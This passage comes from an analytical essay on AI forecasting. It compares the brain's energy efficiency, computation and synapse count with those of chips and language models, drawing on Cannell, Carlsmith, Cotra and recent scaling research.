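The brain's efficiency could also indicate how much further chips can improve. Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that if the brain is about six orders of magnitude short of the practical limit, chips could keep improving for perhaps two decades after matching it. But if the brain is already close to that limit, machines will have made most of the possible gains by the time they match it.

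Under Landauer's bound, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is 3e-21 joules, so 20 watts would allow at most 7e21 erasures a second. (Sandberg gives 1.6e22, but uses a value of the bound that is less than half the correct one.) That limit of 7e21 is about 7 million times Christiano's upper figure of 1e15 operations a second. In an interview with Open Philanthropy, the physicist Jared Kaplan compared this use of Landauer's bound to using the world's population as an upper limit on fraudulent votes in an American election.

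To show that the brain is near the limit, Cannell therefore has to show that a synaptic operation needs millions of times as much energy as erasing a bit. His argument has three steps.

1. The minimum of kT ln 2 applies only to a bit that is unreliable or extremely slow to switch. A usable bit needs between 0.1 and 1 electronvolt, roughly 5 to 50 times the minimum.
2. A synapse multiplies by letting charged particles through, and their number fluctuates at random. To be accurate to 8 bits, it needs about 100,000 of them. At 0.1 electronvolts each, all the synapses together need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.
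3. Signals also have to travel. Cannell treats a wire as a chain of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which must spend at least one bit's worth of energy to pass the signal on. By this reckoning the brain's wiring needs about 1 watt.

Together these come to between 1 and 2 watts. Cannell puts the brain's power at 10 watts, so he concludes that the brain is within about an order of magnitude of the limit.

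In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), the forum writer DaemonicSigil challenged each step of Cannell's argument. A computer can in principle recover most of the energy that represents a bit, so reliability need not use up extra energy. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally requires erasing only 16 bits, which takes a minimum of about 0.3 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analogue multiplication. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

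Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers, which turn the energy of each bit into heat, and agreed that he should have said so more often. Reversible computers, which would recover that energy, may never be practical. This defence is reasonable, but it changes the claim from one about the laws of physics to one about what engineers are likely to build.

One objection to Cannell's tile model applies to conventional hardware too. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel ran a contest for the best technical responses to Cannell's article, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* gives the winning arguments. A contestant called spxtr calculated the losses in 100 metres of ordinary coaxial cable. With 1 watt going in at 5 gigahertz, 0.906 watts turn into heat, and the cable can carry about 160 billion bits a second. That is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, nearly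 200 times below the 10 femtojoules that Cannell gave as his lower bound. The example shows that the tile model is wrong as a general law, but not that chips could do as well, because a coaxial cable is much larger than a wire on a chip. Steven Byrnes, another winner, explained that the voltage in a wire 100 micrometres long rises along the whole length practically at once, so there is no chain of tiles copying a bit from one to the next. Gietelink Oldenziel, who had given a talk on Cannell's view, became "much more skeptical".

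Participants in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, the discussion that launched the contest, raised a different objection to the second step. One pointed out that a single spike releases about 10,000 transmitter molecules at a synapse and lets thousands of ions through the cell membrane, and that the cells must then pump them all back. This participant found it incredible that such a process could be close to optimal. The reply was that precision requires many particles, and that a synapse also has to store and update its weight. Another participant argued that even if this is right, it shows only how much energy is needed to do exactly what synapses do, and that thinking may not require all of that.

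Estimates of the gap between the brain and the limit thus depend on how much computation one thinks the brain needs to do. Cannell counted an 8-bit multiplication at every synaptic event and found a gap of one order of magnitude. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose claim Cannell was disputing, put it at about six orders of magnitude. Sandberg used a simple model in which each spike loses about one bit of information, and got eleven.

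Two physicists consulted by Open Philanthropy gave different views of the brain's energy efficiency. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes anywhere near Landauer's bound, and noted that biological systems sometimes use billions of molecules to send about five bits. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert argued that an organ that uses so much energy has probably been under strong evolutionary pressure to save it. Both could be right, since evolution may have optimised the brain thoroughly within the limits of what cells can do. Chips have different limits, so the brain's efficiency is weak evidence of how efficient they will become.

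### What the energy gap does to a forecast

Hardware efficiency changes what a training run costs and how much power it needs, but not how many operations it takes. A run of 1e31 FLOP, Cotra's short-horizon median, would use about 7,500 terawatt-hours at the energy per operation of the Apertus run. That is roughly a quarter of the electricity the world generates in a year, and it would cost about $675 billion at 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. On chips as efficient as a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s, the same run would need 56 terawatt-hours, which would cost $5 billion.

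The gap should therefore be counted in the price of computation, where it could eventually matter, rather than in the efficiency multiplier. Cotra expected the price to fall by six orders of magnitude from its 2020 level, to about 1e23 FLOP per dollar. At 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 4e7 joules, so reaching that price would require 2.5e15 FLOP per joule even if chips were free. That is 50 times the brain's efficiency, assuming the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s. If chips can never beat the brain's efficiency, the cost of electricity alone would stop the price decline at about 2e21 FLOP per dollar. With the price halving every 2.5 years, this would happen around 2056, or somewhat earlier if the cost of chips is included. Cotra's median date is 2052, so even a strict version of Cannell's limit would mainly affect the later part of her forecast.

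Byrnes has argued that the gap hardly matters for running a trained system. He wrote that even if a machine used 10,000 times as much power as a brain, its electricity would cost less than his local minimum wage, $14.25 an hour in Massachusetts. Such a machine would draw 200 kilowatts. At 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $18 an hour, so his claim holds only where electricity costs less than about 7 cents. At 40 cents, a price one critic had received for space in a data centre, it would cost $80 an hour. But 10,000 is far more than any estimate for current chips. At 9 cents, a gap of 1,000 would cost $1.80 an hour, and the factor of 130 from the Apertus run would cost 23 cents.

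This is also why Byrnes, in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, thought their dispute about wires had no direct bearing on the risks from AI. The total supply of power is a tighter constraint than the hourly electricity bill. One reply in the prize discussion put world power production at just under 5 terawatts, enough for at most 250 million machines at 20 kilowatts each. At 2.6 kilowatts each, which a factor of 130 implies, the same supply would run about 1.9 billion. The reply added that chip production was a far tighter bottleneck than electricity, but that energy efficiency is extremely important for robots.

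## Operations needed to perform a task

The energy comparisons mostly assumed that the brain computes at 1e15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reached that figure after consulting more than 30 experts. Of his four methods, he put most weight on counting the signals that pass between neurons and assigning some computation to each.

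### Counting spikes

When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical pulse, called a spike, to the synapses it forms with other neurons. Carlsmith, like Olin-Ammentorp, puts the number of synapses at 1e14 to 1e15, and he estimates that the average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. So between 1e13 and 1e15 spikes arrive at synapses every second. He rejects older estimates of 100 firings a second because spikes use so much energy and recordings may miss neurons that rarely fire.

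Carlsmith assumes that each arriving spike needs between 1 and 100 FLOP. The low figure is one because a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and a program can imitate this by adding one number to a running total. The high figure covers another researcher's estimate of 40 FLOP for modeling how a synapse's conductance rises and falls after a spike, with some room for other complications. Multiplying the FLOP per spike by the number of spikes arriving each second gives between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s.

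A program also has to work out when each neuron fires. There are only about 1e11 neurons, but the program may have to update every one of them at each time step, whether or not a spike has arrived. The cost depends on the neuron model:

- A simple threshold rule of the kind used in artificial networks, applied 100 times a second, costs 1e13 FLOP/s for the whole brain.
- The Izhikevich model, which reproduces many firing patterns with two equations, takes 13 FLOP per millisecond for each neuron, or about 1e15 FLOP/s in total.
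- The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks separate ion currents, takes 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 1e17 FLOP/s in total.

Carlsmith thinks the last of these is more detailed than necessary. He allows a similar range for learning, and expects other processes, such as slow chemical signals and non-neuronal cell activity, to add little. Because he rounds to the nearest order of magnitude, the total remains 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. His median for a model of this kind is about 1e15.

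Different modelling choices could put the figure well outside that range. If a program had to update every synapse each millisecond, instead of only when a spike arrives, it would need at least 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s. One research group trained an artificial network to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron. If every neuron took as much computation as that network, a whole brain would need 1e21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives this result little weight, partly because the network predicts individual spikes very precisely and a smaller one might be enough. The activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons sometimes varies along only about ten dimensions, so a program might be able to model them as a group, using less computation. Overall, he finds the arguments for lower figures stronger than those for higher ones.

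### Enough computation and the least computation

Carlsmith compares his method to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, 100,000 is enough, but the count does not show how few bricks a better design would need. Similarly, 1e15 FLOP/s may be enough to run a model of the brain's neurons and synapses, but a different design might do the brain's work with fewer.

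Estimating a chip's computation by counting its parts, as is done with the brain's synapses, shows how large the overestimate could be. Nvidia's V100 has about 2e10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 1e9 times per second. Someone who did not understand the chip might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that imitating it takes 2e19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 1e14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. This factor can't be applied directly to the brain, because synapses may not correspond to transistors, but nobody knows whether synapses are the right level at which to count operations.

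The meaning of the efficiency multiplier depends on which quantity the forecaster starts from. Suppose a brain model needs 1e15 FLOP/s, the best possible program for the same tasks needs 1e13, and the best program that developers can produce needs 1e14. The multiplier for the developers' program is then 0.1 relative to the brain model and 10 relative to the best possible program.

A multiplier on the minimum number of operations measures how far developers fall short of ideal software, so it can never be below one. A multiplier on the number of operations a brain model needs can be above or below one, because machines may have better or worse methods than the brain. Forecasters count software efficiency twice if they lower the brain figure because clever software could do the work with fewer operations, then lower the multiplier for the same reason.

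Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected the brain's methods to be nearly as efficient as possible for at least some tasks that use most of its resources. If he is right, a machine able to do everything a person can do would need almost as much computation as a model of the brain. Carlsmith did not investigate Christiano's claim.

He also describes a more practical quantity, the FLOP/s needed by a system that a realistic training process could find. Cotra's 1e16 FLOP per subjective second is best understood as this quantity, since she was estimating what developers would train rather than the theoretical minimum. Her factor of ten therefore compares a trainable machine with a model of the brain.

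### What a language model uses

The rule used for Kimi K2, 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, also approximates the compute needed to run other language models. To keep up with a person speaking 200 words a minute, at one to two tokens per word, a model has to process between 3 and 7 tokens a second.

Consider a model with 49 billion active parameters, half as many again as Kimi K2. It performs 9.8e10 FLOP per token, so at human speed it uses between 2.9e11 and 6.9e11 FLOP per subjective second. That is 1,500 to 3,400 times less than Carlsmith's median for the brain. At the bottom of his range, 1e13, the model still uses 15 to 34 times less. (Attention adds to the model's cost when the text is long.)

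This calculation assumes that words are the right measure of how much data a person processes. Cannell's figure of 1e15 bits of sensory input in a lifetime comes to about a million bits a second, almost none of it language. By his way of counting, a token carries about 3 bits, so a language model would have to process over 300,000 tokens to take in as many bits as a person does in one second. That would need about 3e16 FLOP, or 30 times the brain's 1e15. Nobody would build a vision system that way, but the low figure clearly covers only reading and writing.

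### Hidden reasoning and repeated attempts

Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning, mostly hidden from the user, before they answer. Developers can also run a model many times on the same problem and keep the best result. Both methods improve performance and use more computation without changing the number of parameters. If a model writes r hidden tokens for each visible one and makes k attempts, it uses k × (1 + r) times as much computation per visible token as a single attempt with no hidden tokens.

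| Use of the 49-billion-parameter model | FLOP per second of visible speech | Compared with a brain at 1e15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden reasoning | 2.9e11 to 6.9e11 | 1,500 to 3,400 times less |
| 10 hidden tokens per visible token | 3.2e12 to 7.5e12 | 130 to 310 times less |
| 100 hidden tokens per visible token | 3.0e13 to 6.9e13 | 14 to 34 times less |
| 100 hidden tokens per visible token, 100 attempts | 3.0e15 to 6.9e15 | 3 to 7 times more |

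The table counts the model's hidden reasoning but not the person's thinking before speaking. If hidden tokens count as time that passes for the model, its FLOP per subjective second stays at 2.9e11 to 6.9e11 however long it reasons, because longer reasoning also adds subjective seconds. Long reasoning therefore increases the operations per task, but it increases the FLOP per subjective second only if one ignores the hidden tokens when measuring time.

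Counting operations over the whole task avoids this problem. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s performs 3.6e18 operations in an hour. With the same number of operations, the model could process 37 million tokens, or make 100 attempts of 370,000 tokens each. If the brain runs at 1e13 FLOP/s instead, an hour of human work is equivalent to only 370,000 tokens, which a model could easily use on a long programming problem.

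Some systems have probably used more computation than a brain would on individual tasks. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to be easy for people. At the 2020 price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar, even a tenth of that would pay for 3e19 FLOP. A brain would take more than eight hours to perform as many operations. The conversion from dollars is rough, but it suggests that o3 was much less efficient than a person on those puzzles, even if it used far less computation per word.

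### Equal performance on the same task

As with Kimi K2's training, a ratio of operations measures efficiency only if both systems perform equally well. Carlsmith defines a task by its inputs, its outputs and sometimes a time limit. One of his examples is reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. If the 49-billion-parameter model matches a programmer on such a problem after processing a million tokens, it has used 9.8e16 FLOP, about 37 times fewer than the programmer's brain. If it succeeds only one time in ten, and a test can identify the successful attempts, it needs an average of 9.8e17 FLOP per success, and its advantage falls to a factor of about 4. If it never succeeds, the two systems' efficiency on that task can't be compared.

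The estimate for the brain also covers much more than the task. Carlsmith wanted to estimate enough computation for anything the brain can do, including calligraphy and neurosurgery, and writing code probably needs only part of it. The cerebellum contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, yet there are reports of people born without one whose intelligence was only mildly affected. Carlsmith doubts that leaving it out would cut the estimate by 80%, because it uses less than 10% of the brain's energy.

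One comparison of the visual cortex with an image classifier shows how hard it is to match the two on performance. According to Open Philanthropy's summary of the work, the classifier, EfficientNet-B2, needs 1e9 FLOP to sort a picture into one of 1,000 categories. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the classifier needs 1e10 FLOP/s to keep up. But it makes mistakes that people would not, and the visual cortex does many things besides classifying pictures.

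Carlsmith therefore had to guess how much larger the classifier would need to be to match a person, and what share of the visual cortex does the equivalent work. If the classifier must be ten times as large and corresponds to 10% of the visual cortex, the estimate for the whole brain is 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s. If it must be a thousand times as large and corresponds to 1% of the primary visual cortex, the estimate is 3e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s. Estimates based on the same classifier can therefore differ by a factor of up to 30,000, entirely because of guesses about equal performance.

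### How fast the cost of a task falls

Comparisons between machines are easier, because two models can take the same test. Few developers publish how many operations their models use, however, so researchers often rely on prices. The price of completing a task is

Price per task = (tokens per task) × (FLOP per token) × (hardware cost per FLOP) × (markup)

The price per token combines the last three factors. It falls when chips become cheaper or competition reduces profits, even if the model performs as many operations as before. It also leaves out the number of tokens. A model that costs half as much per token as another but writes ten times as many is five times as expensive to use.

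Gundlach and colleagues dealt with the last problem by calculating the cost of running each model on a whole test. They combined prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used. They estimated how fast the cost fell for a given score, using models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The ranges in the table are 90% confidence intervals.

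| Test | Annual fall in price, all models | Annual fall in price, open-weight models | Open-weight models, adjusted for hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3× (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6× (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.2× (1.5 to 6.8) |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7× (1.9 to 11.3) | 3.3× (1.4 to 7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 4.7× (0.7 to 32.2) | too few models | too few models |

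Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so companies that sell access to them have little room for a markup. Gundlach and colleagues use these models to remove most of the effect of competition from the price trend. That effect looks small on the science questions but large in mathematics, where prices for all models fell 2.5 times as much per year as prices for open models. Dividing the fall in open-model prices by the fall in hardware costs leaves a factor of about 3 a year, which they attribute to algorithmic progress. They divide by 1.43, assuming that hardware costs fall 30% a year. However, the source they cite is titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", which would mean dividing by 1.3 and leave a factor of about 3.5.

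Gundlach and colleagues' factor of 3 depends heavily on which models they include. When they include all open-weight models, rather than only the best-value ones, the price of a given score on the science questions fell by 1.2× a year, and adjusting for hardware leaves no algorithmic progress. They reply that the excluded models may have been built for other purposes, such as speed. This is plausible, but it means their estimate describes the best available models rather than typical ones. The rate also varies with difficulty. Across all models, prices fell 31× a year for the highest band of scores on the science questions and 1.7× for the lowest.

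Some of the improvement that remains after these adjustments does not come from using fewer operations. Larger batches and lower precision, for example, only make each operation cheaper. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) also lists speculative sampling, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them together. This saves time and money but usually takes slightly more arithmetic. The same paper lists overtraining, which means training a small model on more data than usual so that it is cheaper to run. Overtraining reduces operations at run time but requires extra computation in training. *Meek Models* calls the rate of algorithmic progress at run time an open question.

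*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) takes its figure of 3.2× a year from Gundlach and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm that figure. The paper notes that the figure is close to an estimate for training.

Another approach uses model size instead of price. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to perform equally well, divided by the number the model actually has. Among open models without further training after the main run, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls by a factor of 12 a year, and the operations per token should fall about as fast. This is much faster than the price-based estimate, partly because density does not account for how many tokens a model writes. The paper notes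 that the rate depends on the choice of tests and reference models.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found no such trend for factual knowledge. It tested how many facts 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 could recall. A model with ten times the parameters scored about 15 percentage points higher. If density had doubled every 3.5 months, models of a fixed size should have gained about 15 points each year, but they gained about 1.6, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Performance on reasoning tests did rise for a given size, so developers have apparently learned to fit more reasoning, but not more facts, into the same number of parameters.

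The best models have not become cheaper to use, even though reaching a given level of performance has. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model rose 3× to 18× a year, because developers built larger models that reasoned for longer. When they held the cost of the test constant, scores on the science questions improved only about half as fast.

A run-time multiplier should therefore be given for a specific task and date. If the operations needed for a given level of reasoning fall by a factor of 3.2 a year, machines that now use ten times as many as a brain would match it in about two years. For recalling facts, the evidence so far suggests that the gap would barely change.

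## Parameters, synapses and architecture

Comparisons of brains and machines often treat one parameter as equivalent to one synapse. Both set the strength of a connection, and learning changes both. One can test this equivalence by comparing how many of each there are, how much each can store, and how often the system uses each.

### Counts, storage and use

Researchers usually estimate the number of synapses in a human brain by multiplying the number of neurons by the average number of synapses on each. *On human nanoscale synaptome* then halves the product, because each synapse joins two neurons and would otherwise be counted twice. Another method multiplies synapse density by the volume of the cortex. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* assumes 6.6e8 synapses per cubic millimetre, and *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*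 gives an average of 5e8 for mammals. For a cortex of roughly 500,000 cubic millimetres, these densities give 2.5e14 to 3.3e14 synapses, which is within the usual range of 1e14 to 1e15 for the whole brain.

The open-weight models tested in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* have between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. The brain has 60 to 600 times as many synapses as the largest of these models has parameters. Most developers of closed models do not publish their models' sizes, so the paper estimates them from how many obscure facts each model recalls. Several closed models may be larger than any open model, but the estimates could be off by a factor of three in either direction.

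The best-known estimate of how much a synapse can store comes from Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. They reconstructed a tiny block of rat hippocampus from electron microscope images and looked for pairs of synapses that one neuron's output fibre made on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses in such a pair have received the same signals, so any difference in size shows how imprecisely the brain sets their strength. Across 17 pairs, including some from two other animals, the typical variation was about 8%. At that precision, the 60-fold range of synapse sizes in the sample allows about 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits.

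Later estimates are similar or lower. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues found 24 categories of synaptic strength, which hold 4.1 to 4.6 bits (Salk Institute, 2024). *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* gives 1.9 to 3.4 bits. According to *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia*, a synapse may also store information in where it grows. Choosing one of 1,000 possible targets would add at most 10 bits, though a working network might not be able to retrieve all of that information.

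Synapses reach this precision slowly because they often fail to release transmitter when a spike arrives, so the brain has to average over many spikes. Bartol and colleagues calculate that a synapse that responds to one spike in five needs 581 spikes, which takes almost ten minutes at one spike per second.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much parameters store by training models on invented biographies whose information content they could calculate. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings, which a model can only memorise, and found about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cautions that such figures describe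 particular dataset sizes.

Allen-Zhu and Li measured what a model could recall, whereas Bartol and colleagues measured the sizes of synapses in rats. The closest match to the synapse measurement in a model is the precision its weights need, which is about 8 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding each weight to 8 bits did not reduce the number of facts a model stored, but rounding to 4 bits cut its capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

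| | Human brain | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1e14 to 1e15 | 1.04e12 stored, 3.3e10 active per token |
| Useful precision of each weight | 1.9 to 4.7 bits | about 8 bits |
| Total bits | 1.9e14 to 4.7e15 | 8e12 |
| Uses per weight per second, at human speed | 0.1 to 2 | 0.1 to 0.2 on average |

Measured in bits, one parameter is equivalent to roughly two to four synapses, and the brain holds 20 to 600 times as many bits as Kimi K2. The brain's synapses and Kimi K2's parameters are used at similar rates, but only because Kimi K2 uses about 3% of its parameters for each token. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so at a speaking pace it uses each one three to seven times a second.

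### From operations to parameters

Cotra estimated her transformative model's parameter count from its computation rather than assuming one parameter per synapse. She divided its 1e16 FLOP per subjective second by her range of 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second (1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per pass, at 0.1 to 10 passes per second), which gives 1e13 to 1e17 parameters.

The middle of this range is 1e15, but Cotra chose a lower value because she expected developers to prefer designs that do more computation with fewer parameters, since these designs need less data. She shifted her whole distribution for FLOP per subjective second down by 1.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 30, to get a distribution centred on 3e14 parameters. Because she used a single value for the shift, the ten-thousandfold uncertainty in the ratio does not widen the distribution.

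Cotra's figure is close to the number of synapses in the brain, but this only weakly confirms it. Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's FLOP/s already came largely from multiplying the number of synapses by how often they receive spikes. Cotra multiplied that estimate by 10 and divided it by 30, so her figure was bound to be close to it.

In her formula, the parameter count P sets the number of training examples needed, 1,700 × P^0.8, so the assumption about architecture in this step affects the estimate of training compute. The table keeps the model at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second and changes only the ratio. For Kimi K2's design, it assumes five tokens a second.

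| Assumed design | FLOP per parameter per second | Parameters | Examples | Training FLOP relative to Cotra's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of Cotra's range | 1,000 | 1e13 | 4e13 | 1/15 |
| Cotra's choice | about 30 | 3e14 | 6.5e14 | 1 |
| Kimi K2's design, active parameters | 10 | 1e15 | 1.7e15 | 2.6 |
| Kimi K2's design, stored parameters | 0.3 | 3e16 | 2.7e16 | 42 |
| Bottom of Cotra's range | 0.1 | 1e17 | 7e16 | 104 |

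From top to bottom, the training requirement changes by a factor of about 1,600, although the estimate of the brain's computation stays the same. A later scaling result would raise that factor to 10,000. In a comment on a forum post by nostalgebraist (2022), *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Jacob Hilton noted that the number of examples seems to grow in proportion to the parameter count, not to its 0.8th power. In Hilton's example, a transformative model 100,000 times the size of existing ones would need ten times the training compute that Cotra's formula gives.

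### Three architectures

A convolutional network, a common design for recognising images, applies the same small set of weights at every position in a picture. A network that applies a nine-weight edge detector at 10,000 positions performs 90,000 multiplications with nine parameters. A brain has no known way to copy a weight from one synapse to another, so the same detector would need about 90,000 synapses, or 10,000 for each parameter.

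Sharing weights greatly improves parameter efficiency. It should also improve sample efficiency on images, because training on an edge in one corner of a picture improves the detector everywhere. It doesn't change the number of operations per picture. But it makes the network less flexible, because shared weights cannot process the same pattern differently in different places. Cotra notes that the networks above 100 FLOP per parameter per pass are mostly pure image models, which she considered a poor guide to a transformative model.

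Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each pass. Kimi K2, for example, performs about 0.06 FLOP per stored parameter per pass, well below Cotra's range of 1 to 100. Cotra mentioned one such design, but her range describes networks that use most of their parameters on every pass.

It is unclear whether her formula should use stored or active parameters. With Kimi K2's design, using stored parameters raises the training requirement by a factor of 16. The stored count better predicts factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that stored parameters explained 67% of the variation in factual knowledge among mixture-of-experts models, while active parameters explained only 41%. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a dense model stored only 1.3 times as many facts as a mixture-of-experts model of the same total size with 32 experts, even though the mixture-of-experts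 model used 8.8% of its parameters at a time.

But idle parameters do not seem to need the extra data that the formula predicts. On the same training data, K2-Horizon's mixture of experts came close to its dense counterpart with a seventh of the computation. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, 2026) reports that a mixture of experts can outperform a larger dense model while using a third as many active parameters. The design requires fewer operations in training and in use, but is slightly less parameter-efficient.

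**Looped models.** A looped model passes its data through the same block of layers several times. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) trained 116 models that looped a block one, two, four or eight times. They shortened the block as the number of loops rose, so that every model passed each token through 20 layers in total. They found that running a block r times is worth about r^0.46 separate blocks. A block run four times is therefore worth about 1.9 separate blocks, but takes as much computation as four. One of their looped models with 410 million parameters performed as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as an ordinary model with a billion.

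This exponent depends on the model's design and training. It rose to 0.65 when the researchers added channels for carrying information between loops, and fell to 0.38 when they used a common training shortcut. It may also overstate the value of many loops. Chen and colleagues fitted three formulas to models with up to eight loops and used them to predict the results at 16. In the most accurate formula, each loop adds less than the last and the total gain has a ceiling.

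Looping helps more with reasoning than with general text prediction. Chen and colleagues report that, at equal training compute, a looped mixture-of-experts model with 1.3 billion parameters matched the reasoning scores of an unlooped one with 2.9 billion, though it used more computation to run. Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which looped models lagged on factual knowledge but matched or outperformed ordinary models on reasoning.

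| Architecture | Compared with | Improves | Worsens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Separate weights at every position | Parameter efficiency; sample efficiency on images | Flexibility |
| Mixture of experts | A dense model of the same total size | Run-time and training compute efficiency | Parameter efficiency, slightly |
| Looped | An ordinary model that performs equally well | Parameter efficiency | Run-time and training compute efficiency |

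### Does a smaller model have to be less capable?

People sometimes argue that current models must be less capable than a person because they are smaller than a brain.

1. The brain has at least 1e14 synapses, and the largest open models have under 2e12 parameters.
2. A parameter does about as much as a synapse.
3. A system with far fewer weights cannot be as capable as one with more.
4. So present models are less capable than a brain, and will be until they are about a hundred times larger.

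The counts are right for open models. Equating parameters with synapses is roughly right for storage, but wrong by a factor of thousands for shared weights. The argument fails where it claims that capability follows from the number of weights, because models with the same number can perform very differently depending on their training data, training method and architecture. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* describes a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Kimi K2 repairs software that most adults could not, with roughly 100 to 1,000 times fewer weights than a brain has synapses.

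Size limits how many facts a model can hold, but even here comparing parameters with synapses is unhelpful. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion well-trained parameters could store more facts than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. Nobody can recite all those facts, despite having over 10,000 times as many synapses. Storing facts for recall seems to be a small part of what the brain does with its extra synapses.

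### Whether size saves examples

A better argument for the importance of size is that people may learn from so few examples because their brains are so large, and that larger models might do the same. By age 32 a person has lived for about 1e9 seconds and has at least 100,000 synapses for every second of experience. Kimi K2 was trained on about 15 tokens for every stored parameter.

This is compatible with Cotra's formula, in which larger models need more examples. Sample efficiency is measured at a fixed level of performance, while the formula lets performance rise with size and estimates how much data it takes to make good use of a larger model. A larger model can need fewer examples to reach a given level and still benefit from many more. The brain illustrates how much these two amounts of data can differ. At 3e14 parameters, the formula calls for 6.5e14 examples, which is 650,000 times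 the number of seconds a person lives by age 32.

The standard scaling law for language models, the Chinchilla law, predicts how much size can save:

Loss = E + A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

A language model's loss, or prediction error, can be modelled as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the error that no model can remove. For ordinary transformers, Schwethelm and colleagues fitted A = 58, α = 0.251, B = 150 and β = 0.267. With those values, a model with 3 billion parameters needs 1.3 billion tokens to match the loss of a model with 300 million parameters trained on 6 billion. Making the model ten times larger reduces the data needed by a factor of 4.7 but roughly doubles the training compute.

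Even an infinitely large model would still need 330 million tokens, about one-eighteenth as many as the original model, because the data term remains when the size term shrinks to zero. Schwethelm and colleagues warn that their data only loosely determine A and B, so these numbers are rough.

The law also assumes plentiful fresh data, and size helps less without it. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, gave models only 200 million tokens and let them go over the text as often as was useful. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, because it overfitted, learning quirks of the training text that did not carry over to new text. A much stronger penalty on large weights, up to about 30 times the standard one, fixed this. Loss then fell steadily with size according to

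Loss = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

where N is in billions. At 1.4 billion parameters the model is already within 0.04 of the floor, so making it larger would gain very little.

Xu, Wu and colleagues found a related problem in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), using models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Under the Chinchilla law, cutting the data from 400 million tokens to 100 million should reduce the performance of small and large models by the same amount, but in their experiments the larger models lost more. The law therefore probably overstates how much size helps a learner with little data, which is the case that matters for the comparison with people.

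The most favourable evidence for large models concerns memorising facts. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a model stored 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact and 1 bit after 100. Doubling the parameters therefore lets a model store the same facts with a tenth of the exposures and about a fifth of the training compute. If capacity kept halving with every tenfold cut in exposures, a model could store facts it saw only once with eight times the parameters it would need at 1,000 exposures, though this extrapolates well beyond the two measurements. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* also cites a 2022 finding that larger models memorise their training data faster and can memorise more of it before overfitting. However, remembering a fact after one reading is different from learning a skill from a few attempts.

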